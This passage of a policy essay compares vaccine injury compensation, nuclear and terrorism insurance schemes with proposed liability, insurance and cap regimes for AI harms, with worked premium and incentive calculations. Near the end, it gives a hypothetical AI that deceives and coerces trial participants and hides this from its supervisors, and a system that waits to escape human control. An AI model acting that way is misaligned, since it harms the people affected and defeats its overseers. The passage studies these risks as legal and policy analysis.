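After the ruling, the teacher can accept the award and give up her right to sue, or she can refuse the money and sue the manufacturer. If 240 days pass without a decision, she can also withdraw her petition and sue. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that petitioners rarely withdrew this way, but some lawyers have since withdrawn petitions in large numbers. Hundreds of people sued the drugmaker Merck in 2022 over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. These withdrawals help explain why only 25% of the HPV petitions filed and decided since 2006 ended in payment, compared with 86% for flu vaccine.

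In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in the Gardasil litigation that nobody can sue a vaccine manufacturer without first filing a timely petition with the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). The chief special master refused to pay a lawyer's fees in a case where the petition made plain that filing it was only a formality. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could drop the rule that lets claimants leave the program if it hasn't decided their claim within 240 days. This would keep more claims inside the fund but leave claimants with no remedy for the delay.

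*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (Supreme Court, 2011) greatly reduced what claimants can sue over if they refuse an award. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis in April 1992. Her seizures began within a day, and she was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents petitioned the VICP in April 1995, a month after the government removed her seizure disorder from the table. They lost, rejected the judgment and later sued the manufacturer, by then part of Wyeth, alleging that it had sold an outdated design when a safer one was possible.

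The 1986 Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly made and carried proper warnings. Hannah's parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if the company could have sold a safer vaccine, so courts must examine each design. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a six-to-two majority, rejected this reading because a different design could avoid almost any side effect, and the word "unavoidable" would then protect nobody. The Act mentions manufacture and warnings but not design, and the Court concluded that it preempts every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that no regulator was making companies improve old vaccines, so barring these lawsuits would leave nobody to do it.

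Claimants can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning. But the Act generally presumes that a warning was adequate if it met federal requirements, and it lets companies warn doctors instead of patients. A dissatisfied claimant's right to go to court is therefore much weaker than it sounds. An AI statute that copied this language would hurt the families now suing OpenAI, because they could no longer sue over how the company designed ChatGPT, which is the basis of many of their claims.

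### The fund for COVID-19 products

People who say a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in public health emergencies. They cannot use the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). A 2005 law gives the makers, distributors and administrators of these emergency products immunity from almost all suits. Plaintiffs can sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases.

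Under the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), a claimant must file within one year of receiving the product, even if doctors take longer than that to identify the illness. Unless the injury meets the requirements of a CICP table, the claimant needs "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused it. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services decide the claim, and an unsuccessful claimant may ask the department to reconsider but cannot challenge the decision in court.

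| | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|
| Suing the manufacturer | after a petition, but not over design | only for wilful misconduct |
| Time to file | three years from first symptom | one year from use |
| Pain and suffering | up to $250,000 | nothing |
| Lawyer's fees | the fund usually pays | the claimant pays |
| Review by a court | yes | no |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
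| Found eligible | 13,310 | 149 |
| Awaiting a decision | about 3,400 | 6,756 |

As of August 1, 2026, half of all decided petitions to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) had ended in compensation. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), fewer than 2% of decided CICP claims were eligible as of June 1, and only 90 claimants had received any money.

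The gap alone does not prove that the CICP is unfair, since many of the hundreds of millions of Americans who received COVID-19 vaccines would have fallen ill soon afterwards anyway. But nearly three-quarters of the denials were for late filing or missing medical records, so officials rejected those claims without deciding whether the product had caused an injury. A claimant with a paid lawyer and a longer deadline might have avoided both problems.

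CICP payments are often tiny because the programme covers only medical bills that nobody else has paid, some lost income and a death benefit. The first awards listed by HRSA (2025) include $182.20 for a shoulder injury and $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, the teacher's illness. Death benefits are much larger. Four new awards in June 2026 came to $392,679, of which $370,376 was a single death benefit, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), from a newsletter that follows the programme. That is more than the VICP pays for a death, but it was only the third CICP death benefit paid for a COVID-19 vaccine.

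The delays are also long. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reported that the programme had received 13,333 claims from the pandemic, compared with 491 in its first decade, and had decided about a quarter of the pandemic claims by June 2024. Only about 800 more had arrived by June 2026, but 6,745 were still undecided, so roughly 5,900 had been waiting for two years or more. A fund for AI catastrophes could have similar delays after a surge in claims if it were staffed for years with few claims.

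Congress could move COVID-19 vaccines into the VICP, but had not done so by May 2026. The bigger dispute in 2025 and 2026 was over the VICP's table. The health secretary can change the table by regulation, and news reports have speculated that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long been sceptical of vaccines, may try to add autism or other conditions. Opponents could challenge such a change in court. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes measures that Kennedy's department announced in October 2026, including a clinic for vaccine injuries, a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. These are research and reporting measures, but their findings could later be used to justify changes to the table.

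Earlier administrations also changed their minds about the vaccine injury table. In January 2021 the government issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from it, then rescinded the rule before those claims lost the presumption that a vaccine caused the injury. Whoever controls a table for AI harms would have similar power over thousands of claims, and developers would have reason to lobby them.

### AI funds on the vaccine model

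Proposals to bring this model to AI differ most in how they affect the right to sue. Tran would keep that right and add a no-fault fund, through which the state would pay people injured by products tested in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a government lets companies test new products under supervision and relaxes some of the usual rules. Most sandboxes leave the company liable for any injury, but the relaxed rules can make negligence harder to prove, since a company that followed its special conditions can argue that it breached no duty.

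Tran justifies using public money by arguing that the state designs and supervises the experiment and so shares responsibility for the harm. The need for such a fund is less certain. Tran acknowledges that existing liability rules have not yet been shown to hold back AI innovation, whereas vaccine makers were already leaving the market when Congress intervened.

Under a design published in 2024, a European Union fund would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm from "high-risk" AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them. Property damage and purely financial losses would stay with the courts. Victims would not have to prove a defect. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide harder ones. The companies that provide or distribute these systems would finance the fund. It would largely replace personal injury suits by victims,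 but it could be given the right to recover its money from the company responsible. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk under the AI Act, so the fund would probably not cover a family like the Raines.

In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), Pearl proposed a voluntary fund for crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles. A tax on each vehicle would finance it, and the federal road safety agency would run it. Victims could either sue or waive that right when they applied to the fund. This choice is harder than the one the VICP offers, because a vaccine claimant sees the award before deciding whether to give up the right to sue. In return for the fund's protection, manufacturers would have to share crash data and take part in a design improvement programme.

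Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, suggest a similar fund for autonomous vehicles, perhaps with contributions based on miles driven. It would replace tort suits for victims who took part, and at a minimum it would exclude manufacturers that deliberately broke safety standards. They concede that with fewer cases, courts would be slower to define reasonable care for these vehicles. That would also affect people who chose to sue.

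Pearl also warns that claimants lose the power to demand a company's internal records when a fund replaces lawsuits. Some families refused money from the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks and sued because they wanted to know how the hijackers had got through airport security. Most eventually settled, so suing did not guarantee an answer. The loss could still be serious in the chatbot cases, because a company's test results and internal warnings may be the best evidence of what it knew.

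Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes compensating patients injured by medical AI through a no-fault programme modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. In Sie's view, a tort is a wrong that one party does to another, so a patient who cannot show that a doctor or company broke a duty has no claim, however bad the injury. Sie argues that making every company in the supply chain strictly liable would stretch tort law beyond its purpose.

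This programme would clearly benefit patients who cannot prove a breach, since they would otherwise recover nothing. Patients who could prove carelessness have more to lose. If Sie's programme copied the VICP's rules in full, they would have to apply to the fund first and could then sue only within whatever limits Congress set.

### What could go in an AI injury table

The vaccine table works because a vaccine is a fixed product that people receive on a known date. Researchers can therefore compare millions of vaccinated people with everyone else and see whether an illness is more common in the weeks after the shot. HRSA notes that policy also affects what the government lists.

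Some AI injuries would fit the same format. Using a table, a fund could presume that a car in self-driving mode caused the broken bones of a pedestrian it struck. For the dosing software in the earlier example, the table could list poisoning within 24 hours of a recommended dose above a set limit. Both events leave a record, and the injury follows quickly. Missed diagnoses are harder to list because the disease is already there. If software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient loses the treatment that an earlier diagnosis would have allowed, and the table would have to set a value on that delay for each kind and stage of cancer.

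Suicides among chatbot users are even harder to cover with an injury table. If a chatbot had 100 million American users, the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year would imply 14,000 suicides among them each year, even if the chatbot had no effect. If the table presumed causation from use alone, the fund would compensate all of these deaths, paying $3.5 billion a year at $250,000 per family. A narrower entry could require a transcript in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or explained a method shortly before the death. But someone would have to read and interpret each conversation, and the fund would lose much of the speed that a table is meant to provide.

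Tran compares the opacity of AI systems to the uncertainty over vaccine injuries, where an injury may be real but its cause hard to prove. The comparison combines the problem of explaining why a system erred with the problem of proving that it caused the injury, and a no-fault fund avoids only the first. If dosing software recommended ten times the right amount, the fund could pay even if nobody could explain the error, because the hospital's records would show the recommendation and the poisoning. In a suicide case, the main dispute may be whether the conversation with the AI system led to the death, and removing the need to prove fault would not settle that.

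Tran's other examples include discrimination by hiring and credit software, disinformation, and the loss of privacy. These harms often have no date of injury and no medical record, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. They would fit poorly in an injury table, although a person who can prove unlawful discrimination may already have a good claim in court. A fund that replaced that claim would have to decide how much to pay for the injury, and the vaccine programme offers no guide to the amount.

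An AI injury table would also go out of date quickly. A vaccine may stay on the market for decades with little change, while a developer can alter a chatbot's behaviour overnight. By the time a regulator had studied an injury, proposed an entry and answered public comments, the model that caused it might no longer be in use. Families harmed in the meantime would need the developer's records of the old model to prove causation individually, as vaccine claimants with unlisted injuries must do now.

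## Why catastrophe insurance for AI is scarce

An AI scheme modelled on Price-Anderson would need a first layer of private insurance, like the $500 million policy at each reactor site. But the largest publicly reported cover for an AI developer is $300 million, and specialist AI policies have limits of $50 million or less.

### What AI companies and their customers can buy

The start-up Armilla AI sells policies that pay up to $25 million for errors by a customer's AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI auditors, funded the paper. For comparison, a large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance.

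OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover above these limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that accounts of the figure conflicted. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet, but *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not cover the full amount, so insurers may have paid part of it.

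When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that it may lack "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But brokers also describe limited capacity. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry does not yet have enough for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

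Insurers are starting to withdraw cover that companies using AI already have. Many of these companies' existing policies cover AI by default, because insurers wrote the terms before anyone was thinking about it. Insurers call this silent cover. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

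An insurer may not use an exclusion even after it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most business customers had not checked their policies.

Suppose a small clinic pays OpenAI $20,000 a year for a model that helps write prescriptions, and a patient wins a $1 million judgment against the clinic after an error. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the last twelve months of fees, so the clinic can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. If the clinic's insurer has excluded AI, the clinic must pay the other $980,000 itself, and it may not have the money. The patient never signed OpenAI's terms and could try suing the company directly, but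 would have to prove a case against it. Missing insurance can therefore reduce what an ordinary patient recovers whether or not Congress caps liability for catastrophes.

### What an insurer needs to know

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are chief executives of insurance companies. By CSIS's count, generative AI failed three criteria, struggled with five and passed one. According to the Geneva Association (2026), the worst problems are the maximum possible loss, the average size of a loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers. Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

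To cover a catastrophe, an insurer most needs a limit on its worst loss, some estimate of how often losses will happen, losses that do not all happen at once, and information about how the customer behaves.

An insurer can limit its loss on one policy by writing a maximum into the contract, but it cannot so easily limit the total across all its policies, and neither insurers nor their customers know how much cover would be enough. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike cost tens of billions in 2024. A failure in a widely used AI model could plausibly cost more, since companies are using these models in medicine, lending and law as well as in their computer systems. The potential loss from a reactor is easier to estimate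 because the reactor stands in one known place and an insurer can count the people who live nearby.

Insurers normally need years of claims to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. AI has produced few claims so far, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false answer with the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit. Insurers cannot work out a sensible average from cases like these.

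This problem should ease with time for everyday claims. US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, and Jia and colleagues expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate their frequency. But insurers would need to price catastrophe cover before the first catastrophe, without comparable loss data.

Trout thinks critics make too much of the missing data. In the 1970s nuclear insurers had very little experience of accidents, but they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report of the time estimated one for every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years and the government's meant one every 200 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can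 do with a reactor.

That is a good reason to doubt that AI is uninsurable in principle. But AI is changing faster than reactor designs did. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's tests may have been run on a much weaker system than the one an insurer is covering now. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but this point goes against the company's commercial interest.

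The insurer also has to see what its customer is doing. Otherwise, the customer may grow careless once insured, a problem known as moral hazard. Customers with the most dangerous systems are also the most likely to buy insurance, which economists call adverse selection. In a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, Jia and colleagues found more demand among firms that had suffered severe AI failures, which is some sign that adverse selection is already happening.

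Insurers mostly still lack information about what happens inside these firms. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on AI use and sometimes did not know whether a customer used AI. Frontier developers are even harder to assess. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, which may well have been good for safety but meant that insurers could not test the model themselves.

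This is probably the easiest of the four problems to fix. AIUC already requires its customers to pass an audit against a published standard, with outside tests every quarter. An insurer with a large enough stake could demand the same of a frontier developer, along with access to models that the public cannot use.

### A thousand policies and one model

Accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, is harder to fix. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each to companies that use AI. In any year each company has a 1% chance of a total loss, and one company's loss has nothing to do with another's. The insurer should expect:

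1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million

The number of claims will vary from year to year, but it will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If the insurer keeps $200 million available, it is very likely to survive.

Now suppose half the companies use the same model, and one year in a hundred that model fails everywhere. The insurer then owes:

500 × $10 million = $5 billion

That is 50 times the claims of a normal year. Averaged over a century, the shared failure adds only $50 million a year, which the customers could perhaps afford. But the insurer must have the whole $5 billion ready every year, and the investors who supply it want a return. The table uses an assumed return of 8% and leaves out the insurer's running costs. Its last column adds a cap, which is explained in the next part.

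| | Separate losses | Shared model | Shared model with $2 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $150 million | $120 million |
| Money to keep available | $200 million | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Investors' return at 8% | $16 million | $400 million | $160 million |
| Premium needed per policy | $116,000 | $550,000 | $280,000 |

Selling more policies, the usual way to manage risk, does not protect an insurer when many customers rely on the same AI model. If losses were independent, a typical year's claims would stray from the average by about 31% with 1,000 policies and about 10% with 10,000. But if one model used by half the customers caused losses for all of them, the insurer would owe $5 billion with 1,000 policies and $50 billion with 10,000. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can spread their risk across Florida hurricanes and Japanese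 earthquakes, but a Florida hospital and a Japanese bank may well use the same AI model.

The example is less extreme than it may seem, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Their report, whose 37 co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, is optimistic overall. It forecasts that a business could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data, standards and disaster models. Yet it advises insurers to exclude the accumulation risks they cannot currently insure, such as the loss in the table, a failure at the company that supplies the model.

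### How much a cap would help

Suppose Congress capped all companies' combined liability for one AI failure at $2 billion. The insurer in the example would need $2 billion available instead of $5 billion, and the premium would fall from $550,000 to $280,000. More companies would buy coverage at that price, and more investors might put up money because they would know the most they could lose in one event. This is the best argument that a cap creates insurance capacity, and its arithmetic is sound.

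However, the cap would have to cover the businesses that use the model. The claims in the example are against 500 of these businesses, so capping only the developer's liability would not reduce the $5 billion the insurer could owe. Price-Anderson avoids this problem because its limit also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable. A cap that lowered the premium would also reduce victims' compensation. They would receive $2 billion for $5 billion in losses, or 40 cents on the dollar, unless a pool or the government made up the rest.

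A cap also does not help the insurer estimate how often the model will fail. If the true chance of failure is 5% a year instead of 1%, the right premium is about $750,000 without the cap and $360,000 with it. The insurer's mistake costs $200,000 per policy without the cap and $80,000 with it. That reduction may be enough to bring in a cautious insurer. However, the cap does not make the losses independent, because the same 500 customers would still claim in the same week.

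Nuclear insurance gives some reason to expect that a damage cap would increase private cover only modestly. In 1957 insurers offered $60 million, which is nearly $700 million in today's money. After almost seventy years with a cap, they now offer $500 million. Weak demand does not explain the figure, since owners of large reactors must buy whatever cover is available on reasonable terms. Private insurers might have offered even less without the cap, but it did not keep their capacity growing.

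### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, commercial property policies in the United States generally covered terrorism at no separate charge, much as many business policies now cover AI. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, according to Trout, and large construction projects and commercial aviation stalled because banks often would not lend without it.

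Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any loss, and the federal government shares losses above that if the Treasury secretary certifies the event as terrorism. The government charges no premium, though it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Insurers returned to the market. Britain had taken a similar step in 1993, when the government helped set up a mutual fund called Pool Re after Provisional IRA bombings drove reinsurers away.

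These cases are good evidence that a public backstop can revive a market shut down by fear of a very large loss. They are weaker evidence of how much of the recovery the backstop caused, because insurers also had time to rebuild their capital and no second attack on that scale followed. An important difference with AI is that few insurers could now say how many of their customers depend on the same model. In 2002, insurers knew how to value an office tower and could count how many of their policies covered buildings on the same street.

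If the government covers most of a very large loss for free, an insurer also has less reason to charge extra for a poorly protected building or to avoid insuring too many towers in one district. CSIS notes that Trout and colleagues regard the American programme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, though CSIS does not say how large the effect is. That evidence led CSIS to prefer a design closer to Price-Anderson, in which the industry pays before the Treasury does.

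Waiting is also risky. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but insurers did suddenly withdraw cover in 2001, after a much smaller insured loss.

### Pricing a disaster before it happens

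Under the terrorism programme, the federal government requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. AI policy could borrow this requirement without any cap or subsidy. In August, Carpenter (2026) proposed in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

In the example of the thousand policies, the government might ask the insurer to assume that a particular model gives wrong answers for three days. The insurer would have to find out which customers use the model, read their policies and add up the claims. It would learn that it could owe $5 billion, perhaps years before any claims arrived. If every insurer answered the same question, regulators could also see whether the industry was relying on one model, which no company can see from its own records.

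The exercise would not show whether the failure was likely to happen once in ten years or once in a thousand. The results would also depend on the quality of the scenarios, and experts disagree about what a severe AI disaster would look like. Trout still rates such exercises highly, arguing that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they know they are covering them. Insurers who discover a $5 billion exposure might respond by excluding it, but businesses would then at least find out before the disaster that they had no cover.

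### The case that insurers will catch up

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that concerns about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that policies written specifically for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

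Recent events partly support Abraham and Sharkey. CFC, an insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and AIUC and others entered the market without federal help. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts and insurers to treat each kind of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind need not affect cover for bodily injury or property damage. According to an analysis that CSIS reproduces, product liability and general liability policies still commonly cover physical injuries from defective AI, even though most other combinations of AI risk and policy type are excluded.

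Insurers may not pay under silent cover, though. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media. Many of the families suing OpenAI also complain about design. Their cases differ from Meta's, and another court might read other policies differently, but OpenAI cannot assume that its older policies will cover these claims.

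The comparison with cyber insurance works better for ordinary claims than for catastrophes. Thousands of separate hacks gave insurers the data to set prices, and thousands of separate AI errors could do the same. But one model failing at thousands of companies would be a different kind of loss, and the growth of the cyber market does not show that private insurers would cover it. CSIS points out that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. For AI insurance to supply the first layer of a scheme like Price-Anderson, the largest specialist policy would have to grow tenfold to match the cover at one reactor site.

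## What a cap does to the incentive to be careful

A cap may make an AI catastrophe easier to insure, but it also limits how much a developer can lose by causing one. The cap's effect on how careful the developer is, like its effect on victims' compensation, depends on how much the developer could have paid without it.

### A $300 million decision

Economists usually model care as a comparison of costs. A company pays for a safety measure if the measure saves it more in expected damages than it costs. Its total expected cost is:

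safety spending + probability of a catastrophe × the smallest of (loss, assets, cap)

Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe in the coming year. The developer could spend $300 million on testing and safeguards that would cut the chance to 0.5%. For society this is an easy choice, because the work reduces the expected loss by:

0.5% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

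But the developer has only $50 billion, so it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The work saves it 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million. That is less than the $300 million cost, so a company that looked only at its own finances would skip the work. Under a $15 billion cap, the work would save the developer $75 million.

A $100 billion cap alone has no effect on this developer, because it cannot pay more than $50 billion anyway. If the law also required it to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the safety work and $500 million with it. Spending $300 million on the safety work would then save the developer $500 million in premiums.

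Insurance keeps the developer's incentive to be careful only if premiums fall when it takes more care. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer did the work, it will charge the same price either way. The developer then saves nothing by doing the work, so it has less incentive than it would without insurance. To make the work pay, the insurer would have to pass on at least $300 million of the $500 million reduction in expected claims through lower premiums. A deductible would help a little, because if the developer had to pay the first $20 billion of any claim, the work would save it $100 million even if its premium stayed the same.

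The model assumes the developer owes damages whenever its system causes a catastrophe. Under a negligence rule, a developer that followed accepted practice might owe nothing and would have little reason to take further precautions.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of polluting industries which found that companies with little to lose take less care, including a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. A company that a disaster would bankrupt does have one reason to spend more on safety, because some of that money would otherwise go to victims, but this hardly matters when disasters are rare. In the example, it makes the $300 million of safety work about $1.5 million cheaper.

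### Caps above what a developer can pay

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses the judgment-proof problem to defend a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above that limit does not reduce what the company would pay. Compulsory insurance up to the cap then puts more money at stake than ordinary liability would. Trout argues that the premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

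The table shows how much developers of three sizes would each save by doing the $300 million of safety work, assuming that premiums fully reflect how careful each developer is.

| Developer's own resources | No cap | $15 billion cap | $100 billion cap, fully insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $25 million | $500 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $75 million | $500 million |
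| $400 billion | $2 billion | $75 million | $500 million |

Trout's argument holds for the two smaller developers. For the largest, the $100 billion cap is less than the company could pay, so it cuts its incentive to be careful by three-quarters. The company would still do the $300 million of work, but it would not pay for a $1 billion programme with the same effect, even though the programme would save society $2.5 billion.

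Google is comparable to the largest developer. Trout put Google's net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and its stock market value in the trillions. A cap above what Google could pay would be far too large to insure, since Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A fully insured cap at that level would make the safety work worth $100 million, a weaker incentive than the $50 billion developer had under ordinary liability.

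It is harder to tell how much OpenAI and Anthropic could pay. In mid-2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but both were losing money, and most of their value lay in software and staff. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt either company unless investors put in more money. OpenAI has grown quickly since then without becoming profitable. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Victims of a catastrophe might therefore collect only a small part of what such a company is worth.

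A company's incentive to be careful depends on how much its owners would lose, which can be much more than victims would receive. If a judgment wiped out OpenAI when it was worth $300 billion, its shareholders would lose $300 billion even if the victims got only $20 billion. Safety work that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $1.5 billion to those shareholders, five times its $300 million cost. At Anthropic's mid-2025 value of about $60 billion, the same work would have been worth $300 million to shareholders, equal to its cost. A $15 billion cap might let either company survive the catastrophe, and the work would then save only $75 million in expected damages. A low cap could therefore weaken OpenAI's incentives considerably, even though OpenAI could not pay for a catastrophe.

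Congress could also require insurance without a cap. Most states make drivers carry a minimum amount of liability insurance but do not limit what a driver owes after a crash. If the $50 billion developer had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the safety work would save it $350 million and be worth doing. The extra incentive in Trout's argument comes from the insurance. The cap is meant to keep that insurance affordable, and it is less necessary for a single developer because the developer's policy can have its own maximum.

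In 2024 Trout also argued that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they built, but gave no calculation for that figure. Under a fully insured $200 billion cap, halving the risk in the example is worth $1 billion to the developer, so a higher cap would make developers more careful only if some worthwhile safety measures cost more than that. Some might, since Trout suggested in a 2025 paper that AI safety could require scientific breakthroughs.

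Trout's earlier paper treated judgment-proof developers as a central problem, but by 2025 Trout was surprised to find that most of the leading companies could probably survive a $20 billion bill. That is roughly what insurers could cover, however, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. In Trout's account, the race for market share and founders' overconfidence do more to weaken safety. If so, the model overstates both the harm a cap would do and the good that larger damages would do.

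### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so regulators cannot write rules to replace the incentive to be careful that a cap removes. In his view, the nuclear scheme makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

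Ordinary damages cannot do the job either, because no company could pay for the worst catastrophes. Weil would have courts charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

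0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This could restore the missing incentive in the $500 billion example, where the developer has $50 billion and ignores the other $450 billion of the loss. If a near miss were certain to happen and the jury measured the risk correctly, the developer would owe $4.5 billion in punitive damages without the safety work and $2.25 billion with it. Together with the original $250 million, that $2.25 billion reduction means the work would save the developer $2.5 billion, the same amount it saves society. Even if the chance of a near miss were 10%, the work would save the developer $475 million and be worth doing.

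Courts would have to change their practice considerably. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would also be 200 times the compensatory damages, and courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples because of the constitutional right to due process. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a state could not so easily set aside a constitutional limit.

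The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is a fair answer to those who would leave the problem to regulators, although a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a court can reopen a verdict.

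Weil acknowledges that the scheme fails if catastrophes come without warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a more capable system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would prompt no lawsuits before the catastrophe. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is some evidence that near misses happen, but it cannot show that a near miss will precede every kind of catastrophe.

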